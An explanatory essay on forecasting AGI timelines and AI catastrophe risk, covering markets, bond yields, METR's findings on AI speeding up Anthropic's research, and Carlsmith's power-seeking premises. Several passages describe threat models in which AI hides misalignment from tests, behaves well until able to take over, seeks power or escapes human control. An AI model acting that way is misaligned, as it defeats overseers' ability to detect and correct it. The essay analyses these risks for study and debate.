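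Long waits have the opposite effect and can keep prices too high. Suppose a contract on AI catastrophe by 2050 trades at 5 cents, and a trader is certain that the true probability is zero. Betting against catastrophe costs 95 cents and returns $1 after 24 years, a gain of about 0.2% a year. The trader would earn more from a savings account, so they have no financial reason to correct the price. Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in 2024, which reduces this problem but still gives traders no reason to bet on a catastrophe they expect to kill them.

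An optimist can bet against extinction by paying the pessimist upfront. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not wiped out humanity by the start of 2030. At a real interest rate of 2%, $100 would grow to about $129 over that time, so the bet favours Yudkowsky only if extinction is more than about 35% likely. But the optimist has to trust the pessimist to save enough for the repayment, which probably keeps such bets small and between people who know each other.

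The XPT avoided the problem by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's answers. Traders could also bet on smaller AI disasters, which most of them would survive. But how often these disasters happen is weak evidence about the risk of extinction if the main danger is a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to take over.

In July 2026, Metaculus users gave a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. This figure may be too low, because users forecast for points rather than money, and those who correctly predict extinction would never receive theirs. The same users expect superintelligence about 28 months after weakly general AI, with a middle range from 8 months to nearly ten years. Either they think superintelligence is fairly safe, or many of them answered the extinction question without much thought.

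### What interest rates reveal

Bond prices may contain a forecast of AI, even without a market for bets on human extinction. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish made this argument in *AGI and the EMH* (2023), an online essay they later developed into an economics paper. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.

The argument is that people save to have more money later, and that this money is worth most to them if they would otherwise be poor. People who expect AI to make them very rich within ten years have little reason to save and some reason to borrow. Those who expect AI to kill them in that time also have little reason to save. In both cases fewer people lend and more want to borrow, so borrowers have to offer a higher return. Long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) should therefore rise well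 before the AI exists.

Economists write the standard version of this relationship as

r = ρ + δ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly risk of death from a catastrophe, g is the growth rate of consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1%, no catastrophe risk, θ at 1 and growth of 2%, the interest rate is 3%. If everyone were certain that growth would be 30% a year, a common benchmark for transformative AI, the interest rate would be 31%.

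Investors are not certain, and uncertainty shrinks the effect a great deal. Let p be the probability that, before a bond matures in T years, its owner is either dead or so rich that the payment hardly matters. The bond is then worth only 1 − p of its former price, and its yearly yield rises by about

−ln(1 − p) / T

Evan Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10%. That risk would add only about one percentage point to a ten-year yield, so investors could take it completely seriously without much visible effect on interest rates.

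Short timelines for AGI should have a larger effect on bond yields. In July, Metaculus forecasters gave general AI a 75% chance of arriving by October 2036. If AGI immediately brought wealth or death, that forecast would add about 14 percentage points to the yield on a ten-year bond. Under the same assumption, the LEAP experts' forecast of about 20% by 2039 would add less than two points to the yield on a thirteen-year bond. Long-term real yields in the United States were about 2.5% in late 2025, so bond investors did not both share the Metaculus forecast and expect AGI to have such immediate effects.

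Metaculus users don't expect that either. The median forecast, from only 35 of them, was that the world economy would be growing 7.4% a year five years after AGI. By the formula above, that growth would put real interest rates at around 8%, far below 31%, and rates would reach that level only once AGI was near. Bond prices are therefore stronger evidence against near-term explosive growth than against a near-term system that passes the Metaculus tests.

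Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found, using data from many countries, that long-term real interest rates were higher where people expected faster growth. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi ran a more direct test in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), which examines American bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, this means investors lowered either their growth expectations or the probability they gave to extreme outcomes such as extinction or limitless wealth. The result is suggestive at best, because there were few major releases and other news also affects bonds over several weeks.

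Real yields on 30-year US government bonds nevertheless rose by about one percentage point between the start of 2023 and late 2025. If AI were the only cause, investors would have gone from ignoring both outcomes to giving them about a 26% chance of happening within 30 years. Government borrowing and central bank policy also move yields, and Andrews and Farboodi's finding makes AI a less likely explanation.

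There are also serious objections to the theory. People who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, either to live on or to buy shares in the companies that benefit. If the gains go mostly to a few owners, the average saver has no future wealth to borrow against. Money could also stay valuable in a rich world if it bought something new, such as a much longer life. These effects would hold interest rates down even if investors expected AGI soon.

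The theory also assumes that informed investors can correct a wrong price. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 could bet that long-term bonds will fall and profit as others come to agree. But they could lose heavily while waiting, and if AGI arrived suddenly they might have no time to enjoy the profit. The people who manage most of the world's bonds may also have thought no harder about AGI than a typical survey respondent. So although low interest rates are good evidence that most investors don't expect a transformation soon, they are much weaker evidence that those investors are right.

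### AI systems as forecasters

AI now forecasts about as well as skilled people on the kinds of question usually posted on these platforms. Metaculus regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points in spring 2026. The best human forecasters still have an edge, as four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

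The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI with superforecasters on its own benchmark, ForecastBench. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* warns that the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation, because the superforecasters last took part in 2024. *The copier line* notes that ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price on some questions, and that none of the 527 forecasters analysed demonstrably beat it. Matching the superforecasters on those questions may take little more than copying the price.

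These successes don't transfer easily to AGI. The questions in the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament all resolved within about five months. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Alexander cites a summer 2026 forecast that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics during the year. Repeated errors in one direction are hard to explain as luck, although some of the experts Alexander consulted doubt that forecasting AI is a special problem.

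AI forecasters also had trouble with conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts Alexander consulted thought these systems had improved since then but were still worse than top superforecasters. That weakness matters for estimates of AI risk because many of the most useful questions are conditional, such as how likely a catastrophe is if AI progresses rapidly.

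## Models that extrapolate trends in AI progress

The AI Futures Project publishes its model on a website where visitors can change the inputs and see how the forecast dates change, so they can find out which assumptions matter. A Metaculus median comes with no explanation of how forecasters arrived at it.

The AI Futures Model extends a measured trend in AI capabilities to the Automated Coder milestone, the level at which AI could take over all coding at a leading company. It then simulates a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. The loop leads to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and later to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).

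### From a trend to a date

Until August 2026 the model relied on METR's time horizon, which METR calculates for success rates of 50% and 80%. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the 50% horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

If the doubling time d stays constant, the time t until the horizon grows from today's value H₀ to the required value H* is

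t = d × log₂(H*/H₀)

In May 2026, METR put the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Mythos preview at 3.1 hours. To reach a working year, or about 2,000 hours, the horizon would have to double 9.3 times, which would take 37 months at four months per doubling.

| Horizon required | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 5.5 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 37 months (June 2029) | 51 months (August 2030) |
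| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 44 months (January 2030) | 60 months (May 2031) |

The AI Futures Project has used all four of these inputs. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to four because newer AI models had kept to the faster trend. He also cut the requirement from three years to one because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. In this simple calculation, the two changes together bring the date forward by almost two years. The shorter doubling time alone would bring it forward by 16 months, and the lower requirement alone by nine.

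Every date in the table is after 2027. An earlier date requires each doubling to take less time than the one before. One reason to expect this is that an AI that can plan a year-long project and notice and fix its own mistakes may need few new skills to manage a two-year one. Another is that later doublings will come faster if AI speeds up AI research.

If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon reaches a working year after 25 months, in June 2028. If each takes 20% less time, it does so in autumn 2027. With the 10% reduction, raising the required horizon from one working year to three adds only about two months, compared with six when the doubling time is constant. With the same reduction, the horizon would become infinite after 40 months, because infinitely many doublings would fit into that time.

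Nobody can measure the steepening precisely enough to choose between those dates. When METR replaced some of its tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two estimates covered mostly the same AI models. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also finds strong evidence that progress has sped up on three of four measures of capability. It attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. But a single innovation can raise the pace of progress once without making it rise continually.

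Lifland and colleagues accept that the method has "huge weaknesses". They don't know what time horizon an AI would need to qualify as an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and they say that people disagree strongly about how much the trend should steepen.

### From *AI 2027* to August 2026

*AI 2027*, which members of the group published in April 2025, describes a fictional company that automates coding and then AI research during 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year. These members' own medians were already later than that, and by January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. Both then moved their medians earlier twice in eight months.

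| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April change came mostly from the new time-horizon inputs. Kokotajlo and colleagues also mention how quickly coding agents had spread, and that some researchers they respect at AI companies still expected automated research sooner than they did. They gave these views only a little weight because many others expected it later.

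In August the group added two methods that do not use the time horizon. The one it prefers extrapolates coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. If U is the uplift, then U − 1 is the gain over working unaided, and the method assumes that this gain doubles at regular intervals:

t = d × log₂[(U* − 1)/(U₀ − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median inputs were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

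The present uplift is hard to know. METR measured it at between 1.04 and 1.2 in an experiment, but thinks this is too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated it at 4 on average in an April 2026 survey. Starting from 1.2 moves Kokotajlo's date to May 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to September 2027. That twenty-month gap is fairly small given how much the estimates of present uplift differ. The doubling time matters more, since one of ten months would delay the date to early 2030.

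The other new method extrapolates the revenue of AI companies. All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. Lifland and colleagues call this agreement somewhat encouraging, but it would be more so if different people had chosen the inputs for each method.

The authors still disagreed widely. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance that it would arrive by October 2070. These forecasts all assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible.

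### METR's report on Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published the results of an investigation inside Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there, reviewing internal data on unreleased models and interviewing about fifteen employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and does not take payment from AI companies, though companies give it free use of their models.

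Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

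The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) ("Former OpenAI researcher changes position") reproduces a chart from the report showing the score rising by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards. METR estimates that the later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

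Other ways of analysing the same data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers reduces the ratio to 1.4. METR suggests either that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" was redacted. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR's reasons for attributing most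 of the acceleration to AI are also missing, so readers largely have to trust METR on the 80% figure.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's published account of the risk. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it called a speed-up of more than 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but says they may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

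METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers reported "signs of life".

### From twice as fast to 2027

Lifland and colleagues published their new forecast five days later and named the METR report as the largest single influence on it. They calculate from METR's estimates that AI is now making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Simple arithmetic gives about the same number. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is 0.9 above normal, and adding 80% of that increase to the normal rate of 1 gives 1.72. The same calculation gives about 1.2 for METR's low figure of 1.3 and 2.6 for its high figure of 3.

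A speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 is about five months ahead of the events in *AI 2027*. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive, the group's own model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling the pace of AI progress implies a much bigger change in researchers' working speed. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. AI improves through more training compute and better algorithms. If each normally provides half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its usual rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double total progress. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, improving algorithms three times as fast takes nine times the labour, because the effect of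 labour alone grows with its square root.

Cotra's range for the labour speed-up at this point is roughly four to nine times. Cotra then adjusts for the fact that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. The final estimate, which is very uncertain, is about ten times, as if every researcher at Anthropic lived through ten days for each day that passed outside.

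Lifland and colleagues estimated when SAR would arrive in several ways:

| Method | Date for SAR |
| --- | --- |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's "research taste" (skill at choosing experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of the labour speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Trend in how much of its research work Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in the speed-up gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
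| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, adjusted to match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

For the February date, the group ran its existing model with many combinations of inputs and kept the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026. Such runs were very unlikely under the model, so the date is based on extreme cases. The date moves later when the group also requires a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because in many of the original runs the speed-up grew faster between May and November than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7.

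The group drew on these results to forecast that SAR will arrive in 2027 if there is no deliberate slowdown, and to estimate a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. The group describes its work on why the old model failed as highly preliminary. It acknowledges that the new calculations may contain errors, but thinks these are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

Most rows of the table point to 2027, but several use Anthropic's figures or METR's analysis of them, so a mistake in either could shift several dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected an AI-driven speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 this year, so METR's report would not have been very surprising if the speed-up were 1.2. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is AI building better AI with less and less human help.

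### Other possible causes of the acceleration

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in the compute that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli, who at first endorsed METR's findings, considers this a major gap. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute, so experimental compute has probably grown faster than before. Tadepalli uses a model by Greenblatt in which doubling experimental compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helps no more than before. If the effects multiply, that would leave a factor of about 1.5, out of the 1.9, for AI and everything else.

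Google DeepMind's recovery also suggests that better internal AI is not the main source of progress. If it were, a company with weaker models should have fallen further behind. Many people, including Tadepalli, had stopped counting DeepMind among the leading developers because its internal models seemed weaker than OpenAI's and Anthropic's, but its new Gemini models then did extremely well on benchmarks. Tadepalli grants that DeepMind's unreleased models may still trail those of the other two.

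Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at released models could see one jump with Mythos and otherwise the same trend as before. The acceleration is clear only when the chart includes Anthropic's unreleased models. The forecast for 2027 therefore depends heavily on private data from one company, though not on that data alone.

### Whether staff exaggerate their own speed-up

In informal polls answered with emoji reactions, Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up that reached 12-fold in October 2026. Cotra notes that this fits the estimate of about tenfold surprisingly well, but METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The survey had a small sample and poor framing, and its summary had counted a missing answer as a "no".

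Tadepalli tests such claims by asking what people would give up. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. This figure assumes that a team's speed grows with the square root of its size, so matching a sevenfold speed-up would take 49 times as many people. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to that trade.

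OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its computing power to keep the newest AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2. On the same assumptions, this implies a speed-up of about 1.3, which would make overall progress only 10–12% faster. But that is the speed-up over GPT-5.2, which was already useful, so the speed-up over working without AI must be larger. Tadepalli also expects the true figure to be higher.

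The amount of code staff write is no better a measure. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

In August Lifland and colleagues agreed that employees probably overestimate their speed-up, but replied that this bias matters less for a trend than for a level. Staff had reported a rise in coding uplift from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, and exaggeration alone would explain that rise only if it had grown a great deal over the same period. The defence is reasonable, though exaggeration may well have grown, because talk of an approaching intelligence explosion became much more common in 2026. The November extrapolation of staff reports also gives the latest date in the table, so dropping it would not make the group's forecast later.

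### Benchmarks and real research

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the extrapolated time horizon with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. Converting ECI scores into METR's measure gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best models of September 2026. Naam estimates that the horizon for real work is about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the extrapolated horizon is 133 times the OpenAI estimate and 177 times the Google one.

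In the formula above, a starting point 133 times lower adds seven doublings. At four months each, they delay any milestone by 28 months, which moves a 2027 date to 2029 or 2030. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict, which would delay milestones further.

Naam lists several objections to this comparison. ECI may be the wrong basis for the conversion, some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone, and Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. The last objection matters most for the AI Futures Project's forecast, and only Anthropic can settle it. Naam calls on the company to publish the kind of data that OpenAI has published.

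A single number is misleading because OpenAI's agents succeed much more often at some kinds of research task than others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference (running finished models). An agent that completes half of the tasks that long can save a researcher a lot of time, but a company could not leave it to run the research alone.

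OpenAI's own plans are somewhat slower than the AI Futures Project's forecast. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. OpenAI also warns that research has many possible bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't keep pace with the growth in code and experiments.

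OpenAI's data are consistent with METR's findings. AI can make researchers much faster by writing code and running experiments, but OpenAI says its staff still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. SAR must be able to do this too, so a forecast of SAR in 2027 depends on AI's research judgement improving very quickly.

That improvement is becoming difficult to measure. METR warned in January that few of its tasks were too hard for the newest models. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were growing quickly and getting harder to measure. The group originally based its dates on the time horizon, which may soon stop distinguishing between the best models.

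### Limits on computing power

Even if AI takes over AI research, progress could slow for lack of computing power. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop between AI capability and AI research into three links. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Progress can keep accelerating on a fixed supply of chips only if the three links together are strong enough.

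Computing power limits the second link, because researchers have to test their ideas in experiments. Some economists hold the strongest version of this objection, but Davidson thinks METR's report rules it out, since progress has already roughly doubled without stalling. The report does not rule out a later shortage, which Davidson always found more plausible. Some algorithms may also show their value only in very large training runs, and a company cannot do many more of those without more chips.

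METR found no bottleneck that would obviously stop further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). But Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding too. Davidson moved strongly towards an earlier date for automated AI research and only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion to follow. Tadepalli similarly notes that METR studied how AI research is being automated, and that its findings do not bear on how hard the step from SAR to TED-AI will be.

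The AI Futures Project allows for some delay after automation. Since August, its model has included the time a company needs to train a new AI before benefiting from better algorithms, which makes a very fast takeoff less likely.

Mowshowitz thinks SAR in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. Mowshowitz also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as expected rather than possible. Past data on AI progress are noisy, and when a trend accelerates, a small error in the rate of acceleration can greatly change the forecast date. In the time-horizon example, shortening each doubling by 20% instead of 10% brought the date forward by more than seven months.

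## Risk estimates built from chains of premises

A trend model can suggest when AI will automate research, but not whether a disaster will follow. To estimate that, some researchers list the steps that would lead to catastrophe, give each step a probability, and multiply. For three steps, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The vertical bar means "assuming", so each probability after the first is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened. The rule is exact, but the total can still be wrong if the inputs are wrong or if a catastrophe could happen without passing through the listed steps.

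The best-known estimate of this kind comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report Carlsmith (2021) wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where he worked.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith considers only the risk that misaligned AI permanently takes power from humanity by 2070, not the risk that a dictator uses obedient AI to seize control. He focuses on "APS systems" (advanced, planning and strategically aware), which outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. They also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and model the world well enough to predict what having power over people would achieve. Power helps with almost any objective, so an APS system with the wrong objectives might seek power without hating humans.

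| Premise (all by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
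| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Premises 3 and 5 reduce the total most. On premise 3, Carlsmith argues that developers select AI for measurable behaviour and don't directly control its objectives, which makes full alignment very difficult. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets, and tests should reveal many problems before release unless the system hides them. On premise 5, he notes that $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so damage on that scale could still leave people time to respond.

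Carlsmith's running total after premise 4 is 14%. It refers to $1 trillion of damage and is easy to misuse. Hadshar lists it beside the XPT's forecasts for the death of more than 10% of humanity, which is a far larger event. For scale, Carlsmith cites an estimate that Covid cost the United States alone about $16 trillion.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for each premise. The first two premises have since become much harder to doubt, because companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks. Setting both to 100% and keeping his figures for the other four gives about 10%. This update is rough, because what people have learned from building these agents is also evidence about how hard they are to align.

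### Small differences, large spread

Six premises at 90% each give a combined probability of 53%. At 80% each they give 26%, and at 50% each they give less than 2%. Two people who assign 90% and 50% to every premise therefore differ by less than a factor of two on each one, but by a factor of 34 on the combined probability.

Carlsmith's own total ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he entered low and high values for the premises, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. A gap between one person's 2% and another's 8% may therefore mean very little.

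The reviewers whom Carlsmith invited to answer the same questions differed by much more than that. The question sheet, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, asked for rough subjective probabilities and acknowledged that the claims were imprecise. Superforecasters later answered nearly the same questions for the forecasting company Good Judgment. They worked alone at first, then challenged one another on a shared platform, and gave their final answers in May 2023. Carlsmith reports their medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

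| Premise | Carlsmith | Twelve reviewers, lowest to highest | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. APS systems possible | 65% | 10% to over 99% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives to build them | 80% | 20% to 90% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 0.1% to 80% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10% to 95% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | Under 1% to 95% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | Under 0.1% to 98% | 40% |
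| Overall | 5% | 0.00002% to over 77% | 1% |

The reviewer who gave the lowest answer to premise 6 may have misread the question, and the next lowest answer was 50%. The reviewers' ranges for premises 2 to 6 exclude Nate Soares of MIRI, who gave the highest overall estimate, because he used a shorter version of the argument.

Half of the reviewers gave totals of 2% or less, and three gave 30% or more. Two of those three, Daniel Kokotajlo (65%) and Eli Lifland (30%), now forecast for the AI Futures Project. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest total, with 0.1% for premise 3 and 0.5% for premise 5. Replacing those two figures with Carlsmith's would raise Thorstad's total about 30,000 times, to 0.7%.

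Two reviewers can also reach the same total for opposite reasons. Wallace and an anonymous reviewer both estimated the risk at 2%. Wallace gave APS systems only a 10% chance of being possible by 2070 and doubted that aligned ones would be much harder to build than misaligned ones. But if they were, Wallace thought trillion-dollar damage was almost certain and would probably end with humanity losing power. The anonymous reviewer gave APS systems a 90% chance of being possible by 2070 but thought people would very likely prevent trillion-dollar failures. If both reviewers became certain that APS systems will be possible by 2070 and changed nothing else, Wallace's total would rise to about 17% and the anonymous reviewer's to 2.5%.

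The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Multiplying their medians gives about a 10% chance of trillion-dollar damage, not far below his 14%. They disagreed with him mainly about what would happen after such damage. The last two premises reduce his estimate by a factor of less than three and theirs by a factor of fifty.

Carlsmith moved his estimate only slightly towards the forecasters'. Their written arguments mostly did not persuade him, and he thinks their record is less proven on long-range questions. He also thinks premise 6 is largely a question of ethics, where forecasting skill gives them no special authority. But even without premise 6, their medians multiply to only 0.5%, compared with his 5.4%. The main disagreement is therefore over premise 5, which is a prediction about whether people could contain a very damaging AI.

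### Whether long chains make the risk look too small

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *The multiple stage fallacy* that people can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into stages. His example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican presidential nominee. Silver gave each a 50% chance, which makes about 2% overall, and Trump won the nomination. Van Gelder (2016) explains in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* that someone estimating the sixth stage should assume Trump has already passed the first five, and that a candidate who has done so probably has a better than even chance of passing the next.

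For example, suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and each of six steps has a 90% chance of happening in a dangerous world and a 10% chance in a safe one. Each step considered alone has a 50% chance, so a careless forecaster multiplies six halves and puts the chance of all six at 1.6%. The correct figure is 27%, because the world has a 50% chance of being dangerous, and all six steps happen in a dangerous world 53% of the time. A careful forecaster would reach the same figure by raising the later probabilities. Once the first step has happened, the world is probably dangerous, so the second step has an 82% chance. If the second also happens, the third has an 89% chance.

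Carlsmith accepts that his method could suffer from this bias, and he lists two others. People may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case each extra premise lowers the total. A catastrophe could also happen even if some premises are false. For instance, a company might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong commercial incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

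The answers show some signs of these biases. The superforecasters gave 1% when asked about the whole argument, but their medians for the premises multiply to only about 0.2%. This is weak evidence because the figures are medians of separate answers. Kokotajlo's answers are better evidence because they come from one person. They multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% overall. He may have been allowing for other routes to disaster or distrusted the multiplication, a concern he raised in his review.

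Silver's forecast is weaker evidence than it looks because, as the reference entry *Multiple stage fallacy* concedes, one unlikely event doesn't show that 2% was unreasonable beforehand. Carlsmith also replies, in a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, that some events do require many separate things to happen, which a forecaster can overlook by treating such an event as a single step. Van Gelder similarly mentions a supposed tendency to forget to multiply probabilities along a chain, which would make the final estimate too high.

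Carlsmith also wrote a three-premise version to check whether his result depended on the number of premises. Its probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20% again multiply to about 5%. He admits that the check is not independent, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

### Whether lists of dangers make it look too large

Soares accepts that some arguments really are chains, but thinks Carlsmith applies the chain to the wrong outcome. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that survival requires several things to go right, while there are many ways to fail. Lifland makes a related complaint in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He thinks the report asks how humanity avoids catastrophe when it should ask how humanity reaches a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, since surviving one dangerous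 AI does not stop someone from building another.

For anyone who is unsure about the premises, the risk estimate can depend on whether the chain lists steps to catastrophe or requirements for survival, rather than on any knowledge about AI. A person who assigns 50% to every premise gets a 1.6% risk from six steps to catastrophe. If the same person lists three requirements for survival, the chance of survival is 12.5% and the risk is 87.5%.

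The title of *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* suggests the opposite objection, that a list of dangers inflates the total in the same way that a chain shrinks it. Suppose someone lists ten routes to disaster, treats them as independent and gives each a 5% chance. The chance that at least one happens is then 40%. If the true figure for each route is 1%, the total should be under 10%, so overestimating each route by four percentage points overestimates the total by about thirty. The routes may also not be independent. If all ten depend on AI escaping human control, the total could be little more than the 5% for a single route.

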